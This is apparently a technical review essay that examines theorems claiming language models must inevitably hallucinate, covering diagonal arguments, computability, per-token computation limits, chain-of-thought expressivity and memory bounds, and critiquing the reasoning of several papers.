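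Even with only two candidate models, the training text can be too little to choose the right one reliably. Suppose one model gives Colin Merivale's birth month as May and the other gives June, one of them is right, and the training text never mentions him. The text will be the same whichever month is correct, so any rule for choosing between the models from the text alone must fail at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

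Wu and colleagues conclude that the learner needs prior assumptions that fit the facts. They propose assuming that the set of true statements belongs to a class with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of statements for which the class allows every combination of true and false. For the class of sets "n and up", the dimension is 1. The number 5 may be in the set or not, but if 5 is in, 8 must be too, so one of the four combinations for 5 and 8 can't occur. For statements such as "this person was born in May", each about a different person, every combination is possible, so the dimension grows with the number of people and is infinite if there are infinitely many.

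The remedy therefore works for facts that follow a sufficiently rigid pattern but helps little with the arbitrary facts that Kalai and Vempala had in mind. Wu and colleagues describe their findings as primarily conceptual.

### How long is "in the limit"?

"From some point on" sets no limit on how many examples a learner needs first. For a finite list of possible languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan can calculate in advance how many different examples are enough for error-free generation. But if the learner must also complete prompts, no number is enough in general. In their example, both languages contain every string that starts with "a". One also contains the strings of odd length that start with "b", and the other contains those of even length. A learner that has seen a billion strings, all starting with "a", still can't reliably complete the prompt "b". Similarly, a model can't learn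 about one subject from text on an unrelated one, however much it gets.

For infinite lists of languages, Charikar and Pabbaraju found an algorithm that needs a certain number of different examples for each language, regardless of the order in which the adversary reveals them. If the true language is tenth on the integer list, ten examples are enough. But nobody has a list of all the ways the world could be, or knows where the actual world would be on it.

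Kalavasis and colleagues prove that when the examples are random draws, the chance of an invalid output can fall exponentially. After n examples, it is at most C·e^(−cn), where C and c depend on the unknown source. If C is 1 and c is one billionth, a learner needs 4.6 billion examples to bring the chance down to 1%. With another source it might need fifty examples, and we can't tell from the theorem which case applies.

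Kalavasis and colleagues obtained their impossibility result with random examples, so breadth is hard to achieve even without an adversary who orders the examples to mislead the learner. The adversary is therefore less of a weakness in the theory than it may seem, even though nobody arranges the text of the web that way.

A better objection is that real models produce texts of limited length, so the number of possible texts is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and at most 1,000 tokens per text, there are about 10^4,699. The impossibility result doesn't hold for finite languages, because the learner eventually sees every valid string and can then identify the language by listing them. No real learner will get that far, so infinite languages are arguably a fair idealisation of very large ones. But the same reasoning weakens the guarantee that a learner will eventually stop making errors,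 because that could take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

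## Does computability theory prove that every model must hallucinate?

In the learning games of Gold and of Kleinberg and Mullainathan, the truth is always on a list that the learner has. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) drops that assumption and proves that no training procedure can guarantee an error-free model whatever the truth is. The paper concludes that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. The proof is short and correct, but that conclusion needs premises that the proof doesn't supply.

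### One right answer to every question

Xu and colleagues avoid having to define truth by working in a "formal world", which pairs every possible question with exactly one correct answer. This pairing is the ground-truth function. It must be computable, which means that some program, given enough time and memory, always stops with the correct answer. The models are computable too. In training, a model may see any finite number of questions with their correct answers.

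A model hallucinates in this sense if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from the ground truth, even if that is one question in a trillion. It doesn't matter how plausible or confident the wrong answer is. "I don't know" also counts as an error wherever the ground truth is something else.

### The diagonal argument

The proof adapts a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models in rows and the questions in columns, and fill in each model's answers:

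| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Model B | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Model C | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Ground truth | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The true answers, in the last row, are chosen to contradict the models. For question 1, the true answer is one more than A's. For question 2, it is one more than the larger of A's and B's answers, and for question 3, it is one more than the largest of all three models' answers. A is therefore wrong about every question, B about questions 2 and 3, and C about question 3.

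The table can have infinitely many rows and columns. Each model makes infinitely many errors. The fiftieth, for example, will be wrong about question 50 and every later question. More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues give every stage of every model's training its own row.

This works for any list of models that a program can generate. One such list contains every model whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. According to Xu and colleagues, that includes all current language models. But no program can list exactly the programs that always stop. If one could, the program that computes the last row of the table would be on the list, say in row 50, and its answer to question 50 would have to differ from itself.

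For computable models in general, Xu and colleagues therefore apply the argument to one model at a time. Every model fails in some formal world, but that world may differ from model to model. A program that computes the last row of the table makes no errors in the table's world.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved a stronger version, in which there is a single world where every computable model gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions. The truth in that world can't be computable, since a program that computed it would be an error-free model.

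### From the formal world to ours

Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to the real world because the formal world is part of it. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise extends the theorem to practical applications, on the grounds that real models are computable. But the theorem only shows that for each model there is some ground truth the model gets wrong. Real facts, such as the capital of France or the sum of 3 and 8, were not chosen to contradict a chatbot. Concluding that a particular chatbot must err in our world therefore requires a further assumption, that our world is one of those the chatbot gets wrong. Xu and colleagues' abstract more carefully claims that models will hallucinate if used as "general problem solvers", meaning that they would have to learn every computable function.

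Their most concrete example is an ordering, such as a ranking of films. A model learns how the first 100 films compare, then must say which of two new films ranks higher. Whichever it picks, the ranking puts the other one first. The training data fit both orders, so a faster or cleverer computer would do no better. The model lacks the information to choose between them, much as it does with a birthday it has never seen.

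Xu and colleagues also tested five models, including GPT-4, on ordering strings. They disguised binary numbers by writing "a" for 1 and "b" for 0, gave examples of which strings came before which, and asked about other pairs. Every model failed. The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because the strings were in ordinary numerical order, which a very short program can compute. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to a deficiency in reasoning.

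They also prove that if a program can list all the candidate ground truths, some model will make no more errors after a finite number of examples. The model can always use the first candidate on the list that fits the examples so far, as Gold's learner can when it also sees labelled invalid strings. The impossibility therefore comes from requiring the model to work for every computable ground truth.

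Xu and colleagues are more cautious than their title when they call their general theorem "inapplicable" to models that use search engines, databases or other tools, which supply information about the truth beyond the training examples. The theorem does apply to a model that checks its own reasoning and to a group of models that vote, because each is still one computable model. Xu and colleagues also say that nobody should let a model make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids, and they call this a direct corollary. The advice may be good, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives no error rate. To justify it, one would have to measure how often the model fails at the task in question.

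### Gödel and the halting problem

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) claims more broadly that every stage of a model's work, from its training data to the checking of its answers, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations, and that no improvement can change this. The argument relies on two results from the 1930s.

Kurt Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that if a system of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a program, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed, again by the diagonal argument, that no program can do this in every case. If one could, we could write a second program that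 uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever".

Banerjee and colleagues begin with the claim that no training data can contain every true fact. This is correct and doesn't require Gödel's theorems, since there are infinitely many true sums and any dataset is finite. They then imagine a model stating that some true facts lie outside its training data. If that statement is false, it is a hallucination. If it is true, they still count it as a hallucination because the data can't verify it. The argument therefore assumes that a true statement the data can't verify is a hallucination. It also assumes that data can never verify a fact they don't contain, which is wrong for arithmetic, where the rules are enough to check a new sum.

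On retrieval, Banerjee and colleagues describe a model as a program that should accept only the correct answer to a prompt, and argue that no general test can tell whether a program does so. In their proof, they confuse "accepts only Paris" with "accepts Paris". A program that accepts both Paris and Rome meets the second condition but not the first.

One can repair this proof by changing the program under test so that it rejects everything except Paris. But the repaired proof shows only that no single test works for all possible programs, not that any particular program retrieves the wrong fact. For example, a program that looks up a name in a phone book by comparing the entries one by one finds the right number every time.

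The paper's argument that models can't reliably work out what a user means has the same form and the same gap. Its example is "What is the meaning of lead?", which could be about the metal or about leadership. The difficulty is real, but it arises because the prompt leaves out information that the model could ask for, which has nothing to do with undecidability.

For the writing stage, Banerjee and colleagues argue as follows:

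1. No program can predict whether an arbitrary language model will stop.
2. A model therefore can't predict what it will write.
3. It can therefore write anything at all, including falsehoods.

The first step relies on a paper by Dale Schuurmans about models with added memory, so it assumes that the model has unlimited memory and time. An ordinary chatbot has a maximum length for its answers, so it will always stop, and we can find out what it will write by running it.

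The third step fails even without a limit. A program can be written to simulate any other program and print a zero after each step. Nobody can predict in general how many zeros it will print, but it will never print anything else. And an output that can't be predicted can still be checked before a user sees it.

The last argument, about fact-checking, contradicts its own assumptions. Banerjee and colleagues assume an ideal model, a program that gives the perfect response to every prompt, and define a hallucination as any response that differs from the ideal one by even one character. They then claim that no fact-checker can correct every response in a finite number of steps. But their fact-checker has access to the ideal model, so it can replace the response with the ideal one. By their definition, the ideal model is also a language model that never hallucinates.

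They illustrate this with a prompt that tells a model to keep inserting countdown sentences, such as "Exactly five more words left", before its previous text. A complete response would have to be infinitely long. They treat the finite attempts by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as hallucinations, but a model could correctly reply that no finite text satisfies the instruction.

Suzuki and colleagues make the same point about questions that mathematics can't settle. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, infers from the work of Gödel and Turing that no model can give an absolutely correct answer to such questions. But a model asked whether the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets) is true can correctly answer that the usual axioms neither prove nor disprove it.

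Most language models still have a non-zero probability of hallucinating, because they give almost every text at least a tiny probability. Showing this doesn't require Gödel's or Turing's theorems, and it doesn't establish a minimum error rate.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki and colleagues accept that every model can fail on infinitely many questions, but argue that this doesn't matter in practice because even infinitely many questions can together have a very small probability of being asked.

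Suppose that users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. In a world like the one in the table, the twenty-first model may be right about the first 20 questions but is wrong about all the later ones. The probability that a user asks one of the later questions is 1/2²⁰, so the model answers only about one in a million users' questions incorrectly, even though there are infinitely many questions it would get wrong.

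They then prove that a training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the ground truth is and however users choose their questions. Hallucination here means any response outside a set of acceptable ones. The result has these conditions:

- The training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as the users' questions.
- Every training answer is acceptable. (The argument still works, they say, if the most common answer to each question is acceptable.)
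- There are enough examples. To know in advance how many are enough, one also needs some information about how long users' questions tend to be.

The method can be as trivial as a program that memorises every question and answer in the training data and gives a blank response to anything else. Suzuki and colleagues use this program, though they don't recommend it for real use. In the example above, the program would fail on about 0.14% of questions after 1,000 training examples and about 0.00014% after a million, even if every blank response counts as a hallucination.

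The outcome depends heavily on what users ask. If they choose evenly among a million questions, the same program fails at least 99.9% of the time after 1,000 examples, and still about 37% of the time after a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any training method and any fixed number of examples, some combination of ground truth and users' questions gives an average error rate of at least 50%. The guarantee is therefore only that some amount of data is enough for each distribution of questions, and that amount may be absurdly large. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and the proof does not rely on any assumption about which of them people use. The patterns in real language should enormously reduce the amount of data needed, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

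This is still an effective reply to the diagonal argument, because it shows that infinitely many failures set no minimum on the error rate, even in the worst possible world. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations that cause trouble must be explained by the data or the algorithm (including its computing time), not by the diagonal argument. They compare this with data compression, where engineers routinely accept very unlikely failures. Whether a low probability of failure is acceptable depends on the use, though.

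*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to the condition that training data represent what users will ask. In an open world, new situations keep arising, so no finite training data can guarantee correct answers to every future question. The condition is unrealistic for a general chatbot. But this objection replaces the diagonal argument with the old philosophical problem of induction, which is that past observations never guarantee the next one. We can't infer from the lack of a guarantee how often a model will be wrong, and a model can still say that it is unsure.

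### Does the lookup table refute the theorem?

Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It seems to be a counterexample to the claim that every model hallucinates, though that depends on how "hallucinate" is defined.

Xu and colleagues' formal definition gives each question one correct answer, so "I don't know" is an error whenever the correct answer is something else. Under that definition, a program that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" hallucinates on nearly every question outside its database. But the program never hallucinates in the ordinary sense of stating a confident falsehood. Kalai and colleagues have therefore shown that the theorem's conclusion, that every language model must hallucinate, is false for the ordinary meaning of the word, though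 they have not found a mistake in the proof.

Xu and colleagues partly agree. In their discussion, they write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition implies the opposite. They add that any model that answers some question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". The same is true of the calculator. Its answer of 11 for 3 + 8 is wrong in a formal world where the correct answer is 12, but that is no reason to repair the calculator.

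Other diagonal arguments explicitly rule out abstention as an acceptable answer. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proposes asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces is wrong by definition, and the paper counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. That is reasonable, but a refusal doesn't mislead anyone the way a false citation does.

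Abstention does have a drawback, which computability theory can describe precisely. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers yes-or-no questions and counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination. A program that must always answer "yes" or "no" will get some questions wrong in any family that no program can fully decide, such as the halting problem. This result doesn't rely on a truth invented to contradict the program, as the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues does, because whether a given program stops is already a fact.

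Imamura considers a program that may also abstain. It must answer "yes" to every statement that follows from the axioms of arithmetic and "no" to every statement that they refute, but it may give any response to the rest. No program that always stops can do this, even with the option to abstain.

A cautious program could search for a proof or a refutation for an hour and abstain if it found neither. It would never give a wrong answer, but it would abstain on some statements whose proofs take longer to find. A two-hour limit would let it settle more of them, but some would remain however long the limit. On undecidable questions of this kind, a program can therefore avoid errors only by leaving some questions unanswered. If the statements involve only addition and not multiplication, a program can decide every one of them. Imamura stresses that none of these results estimates how often real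 models hallucinate.

### People, calculators and other programs

The diagonal argument uses nothing about a model except its answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents this as a strength, since the result holds whatever the model's design, training or wording of prompts. But the result also holds if the rows of the table aren't language models. For example, a quizmaster who chooses the correct answers after reading three contestants' sheets can ensure that each contestant gets at least one question wrong, however much they know.

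The same is true of encyclopedias, spreadsheets and pocket calculators. The argument therefore can't explain why chatbots invent birthdays and calculators don't, or why one chatbot does it more often than another. Suzuki and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many mathematical functions no computer can compute, yet computers are still useful for the rest.

Undecidable questions are a more genuine limit, and they constrain every computer program, not only language models. They constrain people too if a computer could in principle reproduce human reasoning, which philosophers dispute. In practice, mathematicians also face statements they can neither prove nor refute. They usually abstain by calling the question open instead of presenting a guess as a theorem.

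## Does a fixed amount of computation per answer force errors?

No program can solve an undecidable problem, however long it runs. A chatbot is also limited in how much arithmetic it does before it writes each token. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that this limit makes hallucination unavoidable on any sufficiently demanding task. It extends the argument to agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes. The press covered the preprint months later, under headlines such as Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

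### How much work goes into a token

Nearly all large language models today are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the tokens with one another, so that each can use information from the others. A prompt of N tokens has about N² pairs, and each comparison takes about d multiplications, so this work is proportional to N²·d. The model also multiplies each list by tables of about d² numbers, which adds work proportional to N·d².

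With a width of 3,000 and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a layer needs roughly 3 billion operations for the comparisons and 9 billion for the tables. Doubling the prompt raises the comparisons to 12 billion and the tables to 18 billion. Sikka and Sikka leave out the tables, because prompts can now be far longer than the model is wide, and use N²·d as the approximate number of operations a model performs.

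The paper's own measurement shows how rough the formula N²·d is. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. With N = 17 and a width d of 3,000, N²·d is less than 900,000. The measured figure is more than 100,000 times larger and equals about two operations per token for each of the model's roughly 3 billion internal numbers. The formula can still describe how the work grows for very long prompts, but it isn't a count of operations.

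Sikka and Sikka are right that the amount of computation depends on the length of the prompt and not on its difficulty. In their example, a request to explain renewable energy and a riddle about a square number take the same amount of computation because both are 17 tokens long.

### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. Roughly, if one time limit grows enough faster than another as inputs get longer, some yes-or-no problems can be solved within the larger limit but not the smaller one. For example, some problems can be solved in time proportional to n² but not in time proportional to n, where n is the length of the input.

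From this, Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is less than the length of the prompt. The hierarchy theorem proves that some problems need the extra time, but it doesn't identify which ones. To show that a particular task is one of them, one has to prove that no faster method exists. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so a program that runs in less time than a problem requires may still get most inputs right. Its proof is another diagonal argument, and Suzuki and colleagues recommend care in drawing practical conclusions from such arguments.

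One of the paper's examples is the task of listing every string of k tokens. With two tokens to choose from and k = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings, so the list would be about 21 million tokens long. That is too long for a chatbot to write out, but any computer would have to write just as much. Sikka and Sikka add that a model can't correctly say how many such strings there are either. This is wrong, because the number is 2²⁰, and calculating it doesn't require listing the strings.

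Another example is multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. If the matrices are in the prompt, the prompt contains at least 2n² tokens. For n = 100, that is 20,000 tokens, so attention compares about 400 million pairs, while the task needs only a million multiplications. By the paper's formula, the model has more than enough computation. Sikka and Sikka expect failure once the matrices' dimensions exceed the size of the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix would then have more than 2.5 billion entries and would not fit in a prompt of a million tokens.

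### One token or a whole answer?

The main flaw is that N²·d is the paper's estimate of the work for one token, but a model can write thousands. On the programming forum Lobsters, the user hwayne compares the argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. A processor sorts a list over many cycles, and a model can likewise work out an answer over many tokens. In the matrix example, the product has 10,000 entries, and the model does a new round of computation for each. It can also write out intermediate results and use them later.

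Sikka and Sikka anticipate this reply for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They doubt that the chain helps, first because each step still has the same limited complexity. This repeats the mistake, since many small steps can add up to a large computation. They also argue that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks, which is a real limit. The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle they mention, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. A model could write out the 1,023 moves for ten discs, but 30 discs need more than a billion.

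*On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) derives a more careful version of this limit. A model can't erase or rewrite what it has already written, so the space it needs grows with the length of the computation. A model with room for S tokens can't solve problems that need much more than S³ steps in sequence. Under standard but unproved assumptions, the text needed to solve the hardest scheduling and routing problems would therefore become impractically long as the problems grew.

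An agent can avoid much of this by calling another program. To multiply two large matrices, it needs to write only a line or two of code, and an ordinary processor does the n³ multiplications. If the matrices are in a file, the model doesn't have to read them. Sikka and Sikka include agents in their theorem but don't count the work done by the programs an agent calls. Later they mention composite systems as a way to mitigate the problem, and write that several models working together can "obviously achieve higher abilities". Tools do not make every task feasible. A program that lists a billion billion routes will still take too long. A model may also write the wrong program.

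### Is checking as hard as solving?

Sikka and Sikka also claim that one agent can't in general verify another's work, because verification would take at least as long as the task. But many problems are hard to solve and easy to check, as hwayne points out. Finding a route under 500 km through 20 cities may take a long search, but checking a proposed route only requires adding up its distances.

Matrix multiplication is a counterexample from the paper's list. To check a claimed product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, one can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and it detects a wrong product at least half the time. Repeating the check ten times with new random columns reduces the chance of missing a wrong product to less than one in a thousand.

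The paper's argument is stronger for the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to verify that a route is the shortest possible. Nobody knows a fast way to check this for every large map. But Sikka and Sikka exaggerate the difficulty for 20 cities when they say it involves about 10¹⁷ routes. A method from 1962 reuses the best partial routes instead of examining every complete one, and it finds the exact answer in roughly 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 420 million. That is far fewer operations than the small Llama model performed on 17 tokens, though the order in which a model can perform its operations is restricted, as the theory of reasoning steps will show.

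### Failing to compute and stating a falsehood

Even when a task really is beyond a model, the model can abstain, and nothing in the hierarchy theorem rules that out.

Sikka and Sikka use a common definition of hallucination as spurious, incorrect or nonsensical information, but in their discussion they also include answers that "may accidentally be correct" if the model did not carry out the task correctly. By that standard, someone who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 without multiplying has hallucinated. Sikka and Sikka also propose giving a model any task that requires more operations than it will perform. The model is certain to fail at such a task, but it doesn't have to claim that it succeeded.

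A model does need to recognise when a task is too hard for it. This is easy when someone asks for 21 million tokens of text, but harder when a short puzzle requires a long calculation. Whether models abstain in such cases depends on their training and can't be determined by counting operations.

### When was Ada's grandmother born?

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) argue more carefully for a narrower limit in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. They measure how much information can reach the place where a model produces its answer, instead of counting operations.

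Suppose a prompt lists the maternal grandmother of each of 10,000 people, then the dates of birth of 10,000 women, and ends with the question "When was Ada's maternal grandmother born?" Answering it takes two lookups, first for the grandmother and then for her date of birth. Mathematicians call chaining lookups in this way function composition. To match the theorem, assume that each grandmother is chosen at random from the 10,000 women, and each date at random from 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

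Peng and colleagues turn this into a game with three players. Grace knows the grandmothers, Faye knows the dates, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can name Ada's grandmother. Faye doesn't know which woman Grace will name, so she must send all 10,000 dates to guarantee that Xavier gets the right one. Each date takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, for a total of about 132,900 bits. If she sends fewer bits, at least two lists of dates will produce the same message. Those lists differ for some woman, and if that woman is Ada's grandmother, Xavier can't tell which date is right.

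A single transformer layer is in Xavier's position. At the token where the answer must appear, each of the layer's attention heads (units that perform attention side by side) computes a weighted average over the prompt. All the sentences about dates together contribute only d numbers to the top of the fraction and one to the bottom, where d is now the number of values each head produces. If there are H heads and each number has p bits, Faye's part of the prompt contributes H(d + 1)p bits. The layer must therefore fail on some questions if

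H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

where n is the number of entries in each list. With 32 heads, 128 values per head and 16 bits per value, the left side is 66,048, so the theorem applies to lists of more than about 5,300 entries.

It also gives a minimum error rate, which is the number of missing bits divided by 3n log₂ n. This minimum is about 17% for 10,000 entries and can't exceed a third for lists of any length. But any response other than the right date counts as an error, including "I don't know", so this isn't a minimum rate of false statements.

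The theorem also covers only one layer, whereas large models have dozens, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge this serious restriction. A second layer can look up the date after the first has found the grandmother. They note that the same reasoning would prevent a single layer from answering "Where was Einstein born?" after a long list of birthplaces, if it had to produce the answer at the last token. Chatbots routinely look up facts in a prompt, so what one layer cannot do is a poor guide to what a whole model can do.

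The theorem also doesn't explain the mistakes in the paper's appendix. In January 2024, GPT-4 was told that Aig is the son of Bef and that Caf is the son of Aig, and it answered that Aig has grandchildren. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Three people are far too few for the theorem to apply, and Peng and colleagues call these examples anecdotal.

*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for one layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer, so attention isn't the only cause. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) treats each layer as a round of messages between players. Without relying on any unproved conjecture, it shows that a transformer with any fixed number of layers has trouble with a long enough sequence of compositions unless it is very wide.

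Writing out the steps makes the grandmother question much easier, since the model can first write the grandmother's name and then look up her date of birth. Peng and colleagues prove that when the same function is applied repeatedly, a single layer needs many written steps, and the number grows like √(n/(Hdp)). With the constant from their proof, however, the bound for the layer in the example reaches one step only when the list has about 655 million entries, so it is too low to matter for any realistic prompt.

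### What reasoning step by step adds

A transformer can do billions of operations to produce one token, but it does most of them in parallel. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so without a shortcut, a model with 30 layers can't do 1,000 operations in one pass if each depends on the one before. Theorists compare a pass to a shallow circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. If some of the gates can output the majority value of their inputs, the class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

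When a model writes a token and reads it back, it gets another pass through all its layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t intermediate tokens. For an input of length n, the number of reasoning tokens makes a large difference:

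| Reasoning tokens | What a suitable transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory |
| About n | Every task for a machine with a fixed number of states, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those solvable in time that grows as a power of n |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

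The row for powers of n contradicts Sikka and Sikka's claim that reasoning can't overcome the limit on each step. A task that takes n³ steps is in P, so some transformer can do it by writing enough tokens. But for n = 100, that may take a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal say computations that long are probably impractical with a large model.

Their proof also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified design. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that researchers have since proved the result for unlimited reasoning with softmax attention, the kind real models use. The survey lists connecting these theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. The theorems show that suitable internal numbers exist but don't show that training will find them.

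Some of the limits on answering without reasoning also depend on conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that if TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NL, a transformer without intermediate steps can't decide, for every map of one-way streets, whether a route leads from one point to another. Peng and colleagues' results for many layers depend on the conjecture that certain problems need more than a very small memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even equal P, in which case shallow circuits could solve everything in the table's row for powers of n.

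Researchers have proved some limits for transformers whose numbers keep the same precision however long the input is. Without reasoning steps, no such model can take inputs of any length and always correctly tell whether most of the symbols are ones.

### What happens when the reasoning is erased

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models depend on the steps they write. In one task, a model reads a list of rotations applied to an object with 60 possible orientations and must name the final orientation. The researchers trained small transformers to write the orientation after each rotation. They were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the 1.67% expected from random guessing.

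Models trained to answer without writing steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight, which fits the theory well. He and colleagues treat it as proven that no shallow circuit can do better than guessing on this task, but at the precision they assume, this holds only if TC⁰ is smaller than P. If the two were equal, a shallow circuit could solve the task.

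They also tested open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters (internal numbers) on mathematics problems. When they erased the chain of thought and forced an immediate answer, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, dropped 82 points on a 2024 mathematics competition. Shuffling the sentences of the chain made almost no difference, because the model could still find the sentence that contained the answer. The models had no chance to abstain, so these results measure inability to solve the problems rather than a tendency to hallucinate.

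The same theory explains checking more accurately than Sikka and Sikka do. A checker that reads a solution in one pass can verify it if each step follows easily from a few earlier ones, as each orientation follows from the previous orientation and the next rotation. If the solution gives only the final orientation, the checker must in effect redo the work. A one-pass checker that could always verify the final orientation alone could test all 60 possible orientations at once, and could therefore solve the problem itself.

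Success with reasoning or tools can refute some claims about computation but not others. Sikka and Sikka list finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network as a task that takes cubic time. If an agent runs a standard program for this and reports the correct result, it is a counterexample to their claim that an agent must hallucinate on such a task. It would not refute a limit on one pass or one layer, because the agent used many passes and an outside program.

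When Qwen3-32B was given the rotation task in words and allowed to finish its reasoning, it was right 62% of the time with 4 rotations and 29% with 8. No model that He and colleagues tested exceeded 7.5% on longer lists. Following 12 rotations takes only 12 short steps, which the theorems allow and the small transformers performed perfectly. The large model's errors on this task must come from something other than a lack of computation, such as how it was trained. *LLM Complexity* (2026), like similar work, looks for better predictors. It compares five models on twelve algorithmic tasks and finds that worst-case running time alone doesn't adequately describe how many tokens the models use.

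## Does limited memory force false answers?

Some questions take little computation to answer but require a fact stored in the model's parameters. Guo and Li argue that when this storage is too small, even the best possible model will assign high confidence to some falsehoods. They count every claim outside the training data as false, so the model only has to distinguish the claims it was trained on from all others.

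Computer scientists call this task membership testing. The known facts are the members, a small set within a large universe of plausible claims. The tester gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a member. In this framework, a hallucination is a high score for a non-member.

### A compact memory that never forgets

In 1970, Burton Bloom devised a very compact way to test whether an item is in a set. His method, called a Bloom filter, uses a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, a program puts it through several fixed formulas, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the program recalculates its positions and accepts the item if all of those bits are 1.

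Suppose one book title sets bits 3, 8 and 14, and another sets bits 5, 8 and 20. The filter always accepts both titles, because no bit goes back to 0. But it also accepts a title it never stored if that title's positions are 3, 5 and 20.

A longer row makes such accidents rarer. If members are a tiny share of the universe, any memory that never forgets a member and accepts a fraction ε of the non-members needs at least

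log₂(1/ε) bits per item.

This is about 6.6 bits for a false-acceptance rate of 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%. (An ordinary Bloom filter needs about 44% more.)

Suppose a memory must accept 1,000 facts and wrongly accepts 1% of false claims. Whatever the memory contains, it accepts about 1% of all claims. If the 1,000 facts are a random selection of claims, the chance that they all fall within that 1% is 1 in 100^1,000. Each possible content of the memory therefore works for only that share of the possible sets of facts. To work for every set, the memory needs at least 100^1,000 possible contents, which takes 1,000 × log₂ 100, or about 6,644 bits.

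### The rate-distortion theorem

Guo and Li extend this to memories that may forget some facts and may return any score. Their result is a rate-distortion theorem, which is the usual name for a theorem that relates storage to error. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores on known facts and μ_N the distribution on all other claims. Then

bits per fact ≥ min KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N),

where the minimum covers all pairs of distributions that keep the average errors within chosen limits. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. To calculate it, take each score, find how many times more common it is among facts than among falsehoods, take the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, and average the results over the facts. In words, the more clearly the scores separate facts from falsehoods, the more bits the memory needs per fact. Guo and Li also prove that a memory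 can come as close as one likes to this minimum when there are many facts and they make up a small enough share of the universe.

If a memory accepts every fact and 1% of falsehoods, the formula gives log₂ 100, the same 6.6 bits as before. If it accepts only 90% of the facts and still 1% of falsehoods, the minimum drops to 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.99), or about 5.5 bits.

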